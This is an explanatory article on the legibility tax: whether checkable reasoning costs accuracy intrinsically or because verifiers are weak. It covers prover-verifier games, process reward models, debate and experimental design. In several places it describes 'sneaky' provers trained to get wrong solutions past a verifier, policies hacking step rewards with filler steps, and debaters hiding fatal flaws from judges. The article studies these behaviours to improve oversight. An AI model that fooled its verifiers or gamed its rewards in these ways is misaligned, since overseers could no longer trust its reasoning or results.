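# Experiments that could separate a fundamental legibility tax from weak verifiers

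## What the legibility tax is and why its cause is disputed

The legibility tax is the accuracy a language model loses when its developers train it to write reasoning that someone else can check. Researchers measure it by subtracting the accuracy of a model trained to be checkable from that of a comparable model trained only to reach correct final answers. The term took its present meaning from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of grade-school maths in which the checkable model solved fewer problems than a model trained for correct answers alone.

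There are two competing explanations for the loss of accuracy. On the intrinsic account, part of the loss remains however good the checker is, because some effective ways of solving problems do not fit a form that a weaker reader can follow. On the weak-verifier account, the loss comes from the checker's mistakes and disappears as those mistakes are eliminated. Better checkers would recover the lost accuracy if the weak-verifier account is right, but if the intrinsic account is right, a developer who wants checkable reasoning will still have to accept some loss.

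### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a person, a second model or a program. The model being trained is called the policy, or the prover in prover-verifier games.

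Take a small problem. Ana buys four pens at $3 each and pays with a $20 note; how much change does she get? The policy makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score for the answer | Scores for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 4 × 3 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 8 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 4 + 3 = 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 0 | 0, 1 |

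Outcome supervision rewards only the correct final result, so A and C each earn 1. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here both are 0.5, so A and C get a training signal of +1 and B and D get −1. The update favours C as strongly as A, even though C reaches 8 through two errors that cancel.

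Process supervision rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, usually step by step. If the trainer adds up the step scores, the four attempts earn 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the same formula gives +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Attempt C now gets the strongest push downwards. The step scores also show where B went wrong, which a zero for the answer does not. The learning gain is the accuracy gained from this extra information when compute is limited, and it counteracts any tax.

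People cannot label every step of every attempt in a large training run, so developers often train a process reward model (PRM), a learned verifier that predicts a score for each step. Given attempt C, a PRM might score the first step 0.1 and the second 0.8, missing the second slip. A calculator would catch both slips. It is an exact verifier, meaning a program that judges the supervised claims without error, relative to a stated ground truth. Here the ground truth is arithmetic, so a calculator would pass "4 + 3 = 7" in attempt D because the sum is true, even though the mistake was to add at all.

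Finally, legibility is how reliably a given overseer can tell correct from incorrect work by reading it. Not every study uses the word this way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists earlier studies that measured whether weak verifiers could invalidate misaligned responses, and others that measured whether a human could read and follow the text. A verifier can miss an error in text that is easy to follow. Attempt C is easy to follow, but a hurried reader who looks only at the 8 will accept it. The same paper points out that a trace may be locally coherent and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

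### Where the word "tax" comes from

An alignment tax is the performance, time or resources given up to make an AI system safe, or to make it do what people intend. The post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes (researcher time, compute and pay for human feedback) and delays before deployment. Leike defines a performance tax on a capability as existing when the more aligned model performs worse on it than the unaligned model. He later co-authored the paper on the OpenAI experiment, which cites his post for the phrase "legibility tax".

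Leike preferred to measure the tax in money, or something close to it. If the aligned model needs extra compute at the time of use to get back to level Z, the extra compute is the tax. For example, a model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A gap in accuracy points is a poor measure of the tax, since a few extra samples might close one gap while another might remain however many are drawn. Leike also noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, so a tax can be negative. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, which is one reason to care whether better verifiers could remove it.

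### The OpenAI experiment

Kirchner and colleagues used a large prover and a much smaller verifier from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, though the team also tried other sizes. Both models had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. The team added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard grade-school set, then split the problems so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same one.

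In each round of training, the verifier first learned from pairs of solutions to score the correct one higher. Its selection error is the share of pairs in which it scores the worse solution higher. The prover then trained against this verifier in one of two roles, which the prompt assigned at random. In both roles it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that had worked before tended to stop working.

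The scheme aims for two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of those solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model class could produce. The team proved that, if provers can be any mapping from problems to solutions, an equilibrium of the game exists exactly when both properties hold. There is no tax at such an equilibrium, because the helpful prover gets everything right. The theorem does not show whether a small verifier can ever reach that point, and real training only approximates it.

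The reward formula let the verifier's mistakes affect the result. For each problem, the algorithm centred each solution's verifier score by subtracting the batch average. A solution above the average earned its centred score if it suited the prover's role and lost the same amount if it did not. Every solution at or below the average received −1, whether or not it was correct. A helpful prover therefore received −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scored poorly, but only −0.5 for a wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5. Although the training data included the right answer to every problem, the verifier's misjudgements could still push the prover away from correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues chose this formula to prioritise convincingness. They also tried a reward that prioritised correctness, but saw worse training dynamics and did not run the human evaluation on it.

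For the human evaluation, 75 contractors had up to 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The team collected 15,983 judgements, balanced the correct and incorrect samples, and did not tell the contractors how they were doing. It excluded problems on which a prover's samples were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The legibility scores therefore cover only problems of middling difficulty for the model.

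The initial model was legible but weaker at maths. Training on correctness alone made it far more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and became largely unintelligible late in training. Contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on questions the model could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. By the end of the checkability training, the helpful prover was as legible as the initial model and substantially more accurate, but it achieved only about half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training.

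Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the gap as 60% accuracy against 80%, a tax of about 20 percentage points. Combined with the "half of the gain" figure, that would put the initial model's accuracy near 40%, though both numbers are rounded.

It is hard to say how much of those 20 points comes from checkability itself, and the paper gives several reasons for doubt. The prover's chain of thought was also the solution it showed to the verifier, so any pressure to be readable affected the working-out as well as the write-up. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their measured tradeoff "may be overly pessimistic" for this reason. They suggest using one model to solve and another to explain, which Kim and Lee later tested. Kim and Lee add that the lack of a private chain of thought before the written proof may have been another main cause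 of the tax.

Tuning is another concern, because the OpenAI team did not tune all hyperparameters thoroughly. It mostly adjusted how many samples from earlier rounds went into the verifier's training data, did so for only one verifier size, and took many other settings from ChatGPT's default post-training. The team also used one network with two prompts for the helpful and sneaky provers, and thought this weight sharing might be one reason the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. A model that spends half its training practising wrong answers may well lose some accuracy for reasons unrelated to legibility or verifier error.

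The result also bears on process supervision only by analogy. This verifier read a whole solution and returned one score, without scoring individual steps, and its labels came from final answers. The analogy has some force because both kinds of supervision push the written reasoning toward what a fallible verifier accepts. But errors add up differently when the verifier scores each step. A step verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would, if its errors were independent, flag at least one step in about 18% of flawless ten-step solutions. The OpenAI result does not show how a policy would respond to that.

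### Why DeepSeek did without process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a reasoning model whose developers had tried PRMs, which reward individual reasoning steps, and dropped them. They trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The resulting text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought.

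The team's section on unsuccessful attempts gives three reasons for not using PRMs. The section also appears in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may give poor results and human labelling does not scale. Third, a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy raises its training reward while the quality that the reward stands for stays flat or falls, and retraining the PRM takes further resources and complicates the pipeline. The team still found PRMs useful for reranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged the benefit too small for the added compute in large-scale training.

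Labelling costs, retraining and extra compute are practical obstacles. They give a company reasons to spend its budget elsewhere, but cheaper labels or better tools could reduce them. The difficulty of defining a step looks more like a fundamental limit, at least for free prose. In Attempt D in the table above, "20 − 7 = 13" is correct arithmetic but useless as a step towards Ana's change, so a labeller has to decide whether the score should reflect correctness or usefulness. In a formal proof the problem mostly goes away, because the proof language defines what a step is and whether it follows.

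The claim about hacking is harder to classify as a fundamental limit or a result of weak verifiers. The word "inevitably" suggests a fundamental limit, but the team makes the same complaint about learned reward models in general, including those that score only final outcomes. That points to errors in learned verifiers more than to process supervision. Some hacks don't need a verifier error, though. If the trainer adds up step scores, a policy can raise its total in the pen problem from 2 to 3 by inserting the line "12 = 12", which any exact verifier would pass. *Stop Summation* (2025) identifies summing rewards as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. If that is correct, changing how the trainer combines the scores would prevent much of the hacking without changing the verifier.

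The verifiers of the time were weak in any case. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, compared models on ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests how well a judge assesses worked maths solutions. Its main score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, averaged 83.5 and 83.7 without any training on step labels. The best dedicated PRM scored 78.3, although it had more than twice QwQ's parameters. A smaller PRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, correctly judged only 18.0% of the flawed solutions to MATH competition problems. When Feng and colleagues used the best PRM to pick among answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, it often did worse than a simple majority vote. A policy trained against a judge like that could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to checkability.

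One small result in *DeepSeek-R1* points toward a fundamental tax instead. To stop the model from mixing languages, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This verifier only counts words, so it makes hardly any errors about the property it rewards. Performance still fell slightly, so constraining how a model writes can apparently reduce performance even when the scoring is close to exact. But although a chain of thought in a single language is more readable, nobody showed that overseers caught more mistakes in it. The extra reward term may also have drawn some training effort away from getting answers right.

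The team reports no accuracy figures for its attempt to use PRMs and cautions that its failures do not show that such methods cannot work. The clearest number is therefore OpenAI's 20-point loss, a total that may have several causes. Some of it may be constraint cost, the accuracy that checkable reasoning would lose even with an ideal verifier and ideal training. Some may come from good solutions that the small verifier scored badly, and some from the prover sharing its weights with a sneaky prover. The total does not show how much of the loss a better verifier would remove.

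## State what each explanation predicts

Either account can explain a 20-point loss after the fact. To test them, an experimenter has to say in advance which part of the loss each account concerns, and how that part should change with a different verifier, training method or model.

### Splitting the tax into parts

For a process-supervised model, the measured tax splits into four parts:

measured tax = constraint cost + verifier-error cost − learning gain + training artefacts

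The accuracy lost to the constraint is the gap between the most accurate policy the model could implement and the most accurate one whose work the overseer can check. The accuracy lost to verifier error is the further drop that occurs because the real verifier misjudges some work, so the policy it rewards most is not the best checkable one. Real training runs fall short of both ideal policies, though the learning gain from step feedback makes up some of the shortfall. Training artefacts are any other differences between the two runs, such as worse tuning of one run or the weights that OpenAI's helpful prover shared with the sneaky one.

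The equation is true by definition, because the artefacts term absorbs whatever the other three leave over. It becomes useful when an experimenter can change one term and hold the rest fixed. Under the intrinsic account, the constraint cost is above zero for a stated task, overseer and budget. Under the weak-verifier account, it is zero or too small to matter, and verifier errors explain the loss. The team should set the threshold for "too small to matter" before the run, perhaps at one percentage point. Both accounts may be partly right. A 20-point tax could consist of 5 points of constraint cost, 12 of verifier error and 3 of artefacts.

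The verifier-error cost can also be negative. If the verifier accepts correct but unreadable work, the policy no longer has to be legible, and its accuracy can rise towards the outcome-only level. The measured tax would then be close to zero only because the supposedly checkable model isn't checkable, and a better verifier would raise it. Experiments therefore need to measure the legibility of both models as well as their accuracy, using an evaluator other than the training verifier.

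### Why the constraint cost cannot be negative

Let Π be the set of all policies that a given model can implement within a given budget, and let Π_c be the policies in Π whose work the overseer can check. Write A(π) for the accuracy of policy π on a fixed set of problems. The best policy in Π_c also belongs to Π, so it cannot beat the best policy in Π:

max A(π) over Π_c ≤ max A(π) over Π

The constraint cost is the right-hand side minus the left, so it is zero or positive. It is zero exactly when at least one of the most accurate policies is checkable, no matter how illegible the others are.

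This proves the sign of the tax but not its size. It also makes the intrinsic account harder to support than the weak-verifier account. One checkable policy that matches the best known accuracy is good evidence that the tax is small. But a team that trains ten checkable models and loses 5 points of accuracy each time has not shown that no better one exists, because another training method might find it. Supporting the intrinsic account therefore requires a loss that persists through repeated improvements.

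### How a measured zero can hide a cost

Suppose that the best possible policy for some task has 90% accuracy and the best checkable policy has 86%. The verifier is perfect and there are no training artefacts, so the constraint cost is 4 points throughout. Step feedback speeds up learning, but matters less as both models approach their ceilings. With invented numbers:

| Training compute | Outcome-only accuracy | Process-supervised accuracy | Learning gain | Measured tax |
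|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 50% | 54% | 8 | −4 |
| Small | 70% | 70% | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 82% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 90% | 86% | 0 | 4 |

A team that stopped at the second row would report no tax. A finding of no tax, such as the one in chess, therefore needs a check on whether a gap appears with longer training.

Learning gains of this kind do occur. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on logic problems, with rewards that gave varying weights to the final answer and to a match with the reference reasoning. When all the weight was on the answer, performance on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, fell below that of the pretrained model. Putting 20% of the weight on the reasoning restored it. Measured against the answer-only run, the legibility tax would therefore be negative. Part of the recovery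 might reflect better-written reasoning rather than more right answers, because the study's strict score counts only solutions whose process passes verification.

### How much more step feedback can teach

Theory gives very different estimates of the learning gain, depending on how the steps combine into an outcome.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. With process supervision the learner sees a reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only their sum. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then passes these reconstructed labels to an ordinary learning algorithm. For n attempts of H steps each, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

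H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how many times more often the new policy takes any given step than the policy that recorded the data.

C concerns single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose the recording policy chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, the new policy takes each step only twice as often as the recording policy did, but it produces the full sequence 1,024 times as often. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision only needs the per-step ratio to be small, although researchers had expected it to suffer from the full-sequence ratio. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder than process supervision,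 apart from polynomial factors in H. They infer that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

How far this carries over to chains of thought is doubtful. In a language model, the situation at each step normally includes all the text so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially as demanding as coverage of whole attempts. Process supervision has the same problem, so this doesn't favour either side, but it may leave the guarantee too loose to be useful. The assumption that rewards add up is a bigger problem, because an attempted proof with nineteen valid steps and one invalid step should not earn 95% of the reward for a valid proof.

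Ren and Xie (2026) analyzed both cases in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* When rewards add up over H steps, learning from outcome labels requires more data than learning from step labels by a factor of H, and no algorithm can avoid this. When an attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage of individual steps. Suppose a lock has twenty two-way switches. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need about a million tries, but being told which switches were right would reveal the combination after one. Pretrained models rarely face this difficulty, though. A model that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, independently, already succeeds on about 36% of attempts, so it has plenty of successes to learn from.

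Reinforcement learning for language models usually collects new attempts during training, which the fixed-data results don't cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome feedback is workable in this setting too, under a suitable coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters under outcome feedback, but only about quadratically under step feedback. Together, these theorems allow anything from a modest learning gain to an enormous one. They don't determine how many points to subtract for a particular model, so experimenters have to measure the gain at several compute levels.

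The advantage of a step is how much taking it changes the expected final reward under some reference policy. In attempt B on Ana's change, writing "20 − 12 = 7" might lower the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 0%, an advantage of −0.9. Jia and colleagues also proved that a policy that maximises the sum of these advantages maximises the original outcome reward. Advantage scores therefore give feedback on each step without requiring the reasoning to be checkable. If the process-supervised run uses them, it can reveal a learning gain, but a zero tax would not be evidence against a constraint cost.

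Outcome labels can also improve the step verifier. Fan, Cong and colleagues (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to reason about a solution, label its steps and judge the final answer, and rewarded only the last judgement. After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, its score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above the best dedicated PRM that Feng and colleagues tested. Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much information the verifier's reasoning contains about the steps. The bound shrinks when the verifier can guess the outcome without reasoning, when it still misjudges outcomes after training, and when correct steps do not settle whether the attempt succeeded. On tasks for AI agents, where the link between steps and success is looser, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%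 at finding the first error. Step verifiers are therefore weak partly because of how they are trained, at least in maths, which gives some support to the weak-verifier account.

### Fundamental for whom?

A constraint cost depends on who does the checking. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability relative to a particular verifier, family of provers and range of problems. If any of these changes, the set of checkable policies may change too.

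An unlimited verifier would remove the legibility tax if it only had to separate right answers from wrong ones. It could solve each problem itself and accept every correct answer regardless of the text around it, so every policy would be checkable. The strongest version of the intrinsic account, which predicts a tax with any verifier, is therefore false in this case. A tax can remain only if training also requires valid written steps. A model that recognises the right answer from patterns in its training data, but cannot write a valid derivation, would then lose credit for that answer.

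A legibility tax more plausibly remains for a fixed human overseer, such as a contractor with 45 seconds per solution. Perfect automated verifiers in training would not remove it, because the person's time and knowledge stay the same. If the overseer is a weaker model, the tax depends on how much less able it is than the prover. The tax might be large when the verifier has a thousandth of the prover's compute and disappear when it has a tenth. An experiment that uses an exact program as the verifier therefore cannot settle whether a hurried person could follow the same work.

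Length complicates all of these cases. A novice may be unable to check an expert's one-line inference until someone expands it into twenty small steps. The checkable policy then keeps its accuracy but uses more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If two models both reach 90% accuracy, one with 500 tokens per problem and the other with 2,000, the accuracy tax is zero but the token tax is 300%. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the second model would have to leave steps out or stop early, so the tax would appear as lost accuracy instead. A claim about the constraint cost therefore has to include the token budget, much as Leike's definition of the tax includes the extra compute needed to catch up.

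### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The best theoretical case for a legibility tax relative to a limited overseer comes from research on debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue for different answers and a judge follows the dispute down to a claim small enough to settle. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

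Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a large number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. An honest debater can run a fast test that proves the number has factors. A dishonest debater replies that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Breaking the claims into smaller ranges leaves the same problem. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains an error somewhere.

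Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to make a real debate fail, because the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics questions they studied, where they could construct dishonest arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

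A judge who rejects every argument of this kind loses correct answers, which is a loss from the constraint, while a judge who accepts them rewards errors, which is verifier error. Barnes and Christiano also thought that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can support, in reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step. An expert's confidence may rest on concepts and experience that don't reduce to a short proof.

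Their evidence consists of arguments built by people, so it doesn't establish how often a trained model would produce such arguments or how many points they would take off accuracy. It also doesn't show that accuracy would fall with every verifier. They note that, with enough computation, both debaters could write out their whole proofs and a checker could look for flaws. The difficulty arises because the overseer can read only part of the argument.

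### What prover-estimator debate can recover

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability that each part is true, not find the false part. Alice then picks a part to examine and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns reward only if she gets the direction of his error right, and a human judge settles the last round.

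Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each part a 25% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she then splits that part the same way, the error falls to about 6 points, so she cannot gain much from a flaw that she cannot locate either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can, on average, match any dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts per round. This factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has few parts.

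An honest Alice can also win, but under stricter conditions. She must be able to answer every subquestion, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug, and a majority verdict on those studies has ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. The protocol takes less effort than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence can meet that condition, but a proof that fails if any one step is wrong cannot.

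If a correct answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. So the reply to Barnes and Christiano reduces the set of problems where the constraint rules out correct answers, but some remain. The result is purely theoretical. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the team traced to its definition of stability and corrected. We don't yet know how many real tasks lack a stable argument.

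### Predictions for each manipulation

Some manipulations separate the two accounts only when combined. For instance, both accounts allow the tax to grow with training when the verifier is fallible. It could grow because the learning gain fades (the intrinsic account) or because the policy has more time to exploit the verifier's mistakes (the weak-verifier account). The predictions below assume fair tuning and a fixed token budget, and those in the intrinsic column also assume that the constraint lowers performance enough to measure.

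| Manipulation | Intrinsic account | Weak-verifier account | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | A tax remains after long training | The tax disappears or turns negative | A learning gain may hide the cost; the program may check validity but not usefulness |
| Graded verifier, with errors reduced by known amounts | The tax levels off above zero | The tax heads towards zero | A lax verifier may let illegible work through; a fitted curve may miss a late plateau |
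| More training compute | With an exact verifier, the tax rises towards the constraint cost | With an exact verifier, any tax shrinks towards zero | With a fallible verifier, reward hacking can also raise the tax |
| Larger policy | The tax persists or grows even if verifier error stays constant | The tax stays flat if verifier error stays constant | A fixed verifier may make more mistakes on a stronger policy's work |
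| Separate explainer | The solver regains accuracy, but some correct answers still lack a checkable explanation | A better verifier accepts explanations that a weaker one wrongly rejected | The explainer may be too weak, or may write a convincing argument for a wrong answer |
| Unfamiliar strategy | Accuracy stays lower after the verifier learns the strategy, because the overseer still cannot follow it within the budget | Accuracy recovers once the verifier learns to recognise the strategy | The policy may have dropped the strategy early and never tried it again |

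## Set up a fair comparison of accuracy, compute and tuning

Each of these predictions is about the difference in accuracy between two trained models, and uneven tuning or compute would also affect that difference. So the experimenter has to decide in advance which models to train, what to hold equal, and how small a difference the test can detect.

### Which models to train

A full comparison trains four copies, or arms, of the same starting model:

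| Arm | Layout of the reasoning | What earns reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Free | A correct final answer | Baseline for the tax |
| Format control | Marked steps | A correct final answer | Shows what the layout alone costs |
| Process only | Marked steps | Good scores for the steps | Shows what the step reward costs or adds |
| Combined | Marked steps | A weighted mix of both | Shows what a developer who wants both can get |

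Suppose the outcome-only arm scores 80%, the format control 77% and the process-only arm 72%. The layout then accounts for 3 points of the 8-point tax and the step reward for the other 5.

The format control is easy to leave out, but it matters because learning a set layout can change accuracy by itself. Process supervision usually requires such a layout, since a step verifier has to know where each step begins and ends. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with 1,319 test questions. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Rewarding only the right format, whatever the answer, raised it to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another. Without a format control, a team might credit a gain like this to step feedback. A stronger model that already formats its answers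 well might instead lose accuracy if the layout doesn't suit how it works.

In the process-only arm, the verifier should check only whether the line that states the answer follows from the earlier lines. If it compared that line with an answer key, the arm would receive some outcome reward, and the arms would no longer be separate.

A combined arm cannot replace the process-only arm, because it rewards correct answers even when the steps are wrong. For example, attempt C on Ana's change reached the right answer through two errors. With half the weight on the answer and half on the share of good steps, the four attempts earn 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Attempt C earns the average reward, so training does not discourage it. The combined model can keep its accuracy by giving up some legibility, so a small accuracy gap between it and the outcome-only model is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model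 loses when its work must be checkable.

Some combined methods use step scores even more sparingly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails, partly because a policy can hack PRM scores. Two of the four attempts on Ana's problem are right, so this method would reward attempt C as fully as outcome-only training does. The smaller model in the paper initially failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, so the PRM had no influence on the rest. The reported accuracy gains of about 20% and 12% for two model sizes show that step scores can help where outcome rewards give no training signal, but not that a model keeps its accuracy when all its steps have to pass.

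### What "matched compute" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for several different comparisons, and each answers a different question:

| Held equal | Question |
|---|---|
| Training updates | Does an update with step feedback teach more than one without it? |
| Total training computation, including the verifier | Which kind of supervision gives more accuracy for the same hardware budget? |
| Labelling budget | Which kind makes better use of paid human judgement? |
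| Tokens at the time of use | Is the checkable model as accurate for the same running cost? |

The first two can differ a lot. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to read or generate one token, and about 6N to train on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds these up to 8N per token for reinforcement learning, or 10N if the trainer also runs a frozen reference copy of the model. Leave out the reference copy, count N operations as one unit, and let the verifier be the same size as the policy:

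| Verifier | Generating | Training | Verifying | Total | Updates for the price of 1,000 outcome-only ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | 2 | 6 | About 0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Model that reads each token once | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 800 |
| Model that also writes four tokens per token read | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 444 |

If all arms get the same number of updates, the last arm uses 2.25 times as much compute as the outcome-only arm. If the last arm wins by 3 points, the outcome-only arm might have caught up with as much compute. If the last arm loses, lack of compute can't be the reason, so the loss is stronger evidence of a tax.

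Verifiers are often larger than the policy. Agrawal and colleagues used a PRM with 7 billion parameters to score a policy with 1.5 billion. If that PRM read every attempt, it would need 14 billion operations per token, compared with 12 billion for generating the token and training on it. Verifiers that write out their reasoning can use far more compute. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested verification of finished solutions. Its verifier read 71,628 tokens per problem and wrote 44,761, while a single attempt by the solver took about 6,100 in total. At the same price per token, the verification would cost as much as 19 more attempts.

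The 2-to-6 split is also only a default. In group-based reinforcement learning, attempts that all earn the same reward give the policy no training signal, so trainers often discard them before the training pass. As a result, generation took 89% of the computation in the agent experiments of *Divergent Paths* (2026). Step scores probably produce fewer ties than right-or-wrong scores, so a process-supervised arm would train on more of what it generates. If the outcome-only arm discards half its attempts and the process-only arm discards none, they use 5 and 10 units of compute even with a verifier that only reads, which raises the ratio from 1.25 to 2. Experimenters should count the tokens in the training logs rather than estimate compute from a formula.

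Experimenters also have to decide which computation to count. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) matches only the computation of the training pass, which was the cautious choice there because the new method also generated less text. For a process-supervised arm, the same convention would leave out the verifier's computation. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the computation used to sample attempts before training begins. By that standard, the total for the process-only arm should also include training its PRM.

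Comparing methods at an equal labelling budget can give yet another ranking. A budget of 10,000 judgements covers 10,000 final answers, or every step of 1,000 ten-step solutions. If an answer key already exists, the final-answer labels are nearly free.

Comparing policies at equal inference tokens matters most to whoever runs the finished model. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared a simple majority vote over several answers with a verifier that writes out its checks. The verifier looked better when both methods used the same number of answers. When the researchers also counted the tokens it wrote, the verifier needed 8 times the compute to match the vote, and 128 times to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. A checkable policy that writes longer solutions can look competitive in the same misleading way. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" refers to this extra compute at inference.

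The most useful way to test whether the legibility constraint itself lowers accuracy is to train both arms until their accuracy levels off, fix the number of tokens used at inference, and plot accuracy against total training compute. At small training budgets, a learning gain can hide the accuracy lost to the constraint.

### Tuning, starting points and stopping rules

Using identical settings in every arm can make the comparison unfair, because different rewards may need different learning rates. Hou tried three rates in otherwise identical outcome-only runs of 80 steps. The middle rate reached 52.6%. A rate about three times lower reached 45.4% and was still improving, while one three times higher peaked at 47.8% and then fell to 37.2%. A poor learning rate in one arm could therefore produce an apparent tax of 15 points even without a step reward. Each arm needs its own search over settings,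 with the same number of trials and the same compute per trial, scored on problems outside the test set.

The number of trials matters because the best of many noisy runs tends to look good by luck. If all settings were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would score about 2 points higher on average than the best of two. Retraining the chosen settings with fresh random seeds removes that advantage.

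Equal effort is harder to define when researchers have to invent the process reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts with several ways of splitting text into steps, several mixtures of step and outcome reward, and step scores from model judges, fixed rules and entropy. None gave a useful learning signal across three model sizes and two datasets. These failures show that process supervision is difficult, but they don't show that the models had no accurate, checkable policy to find.

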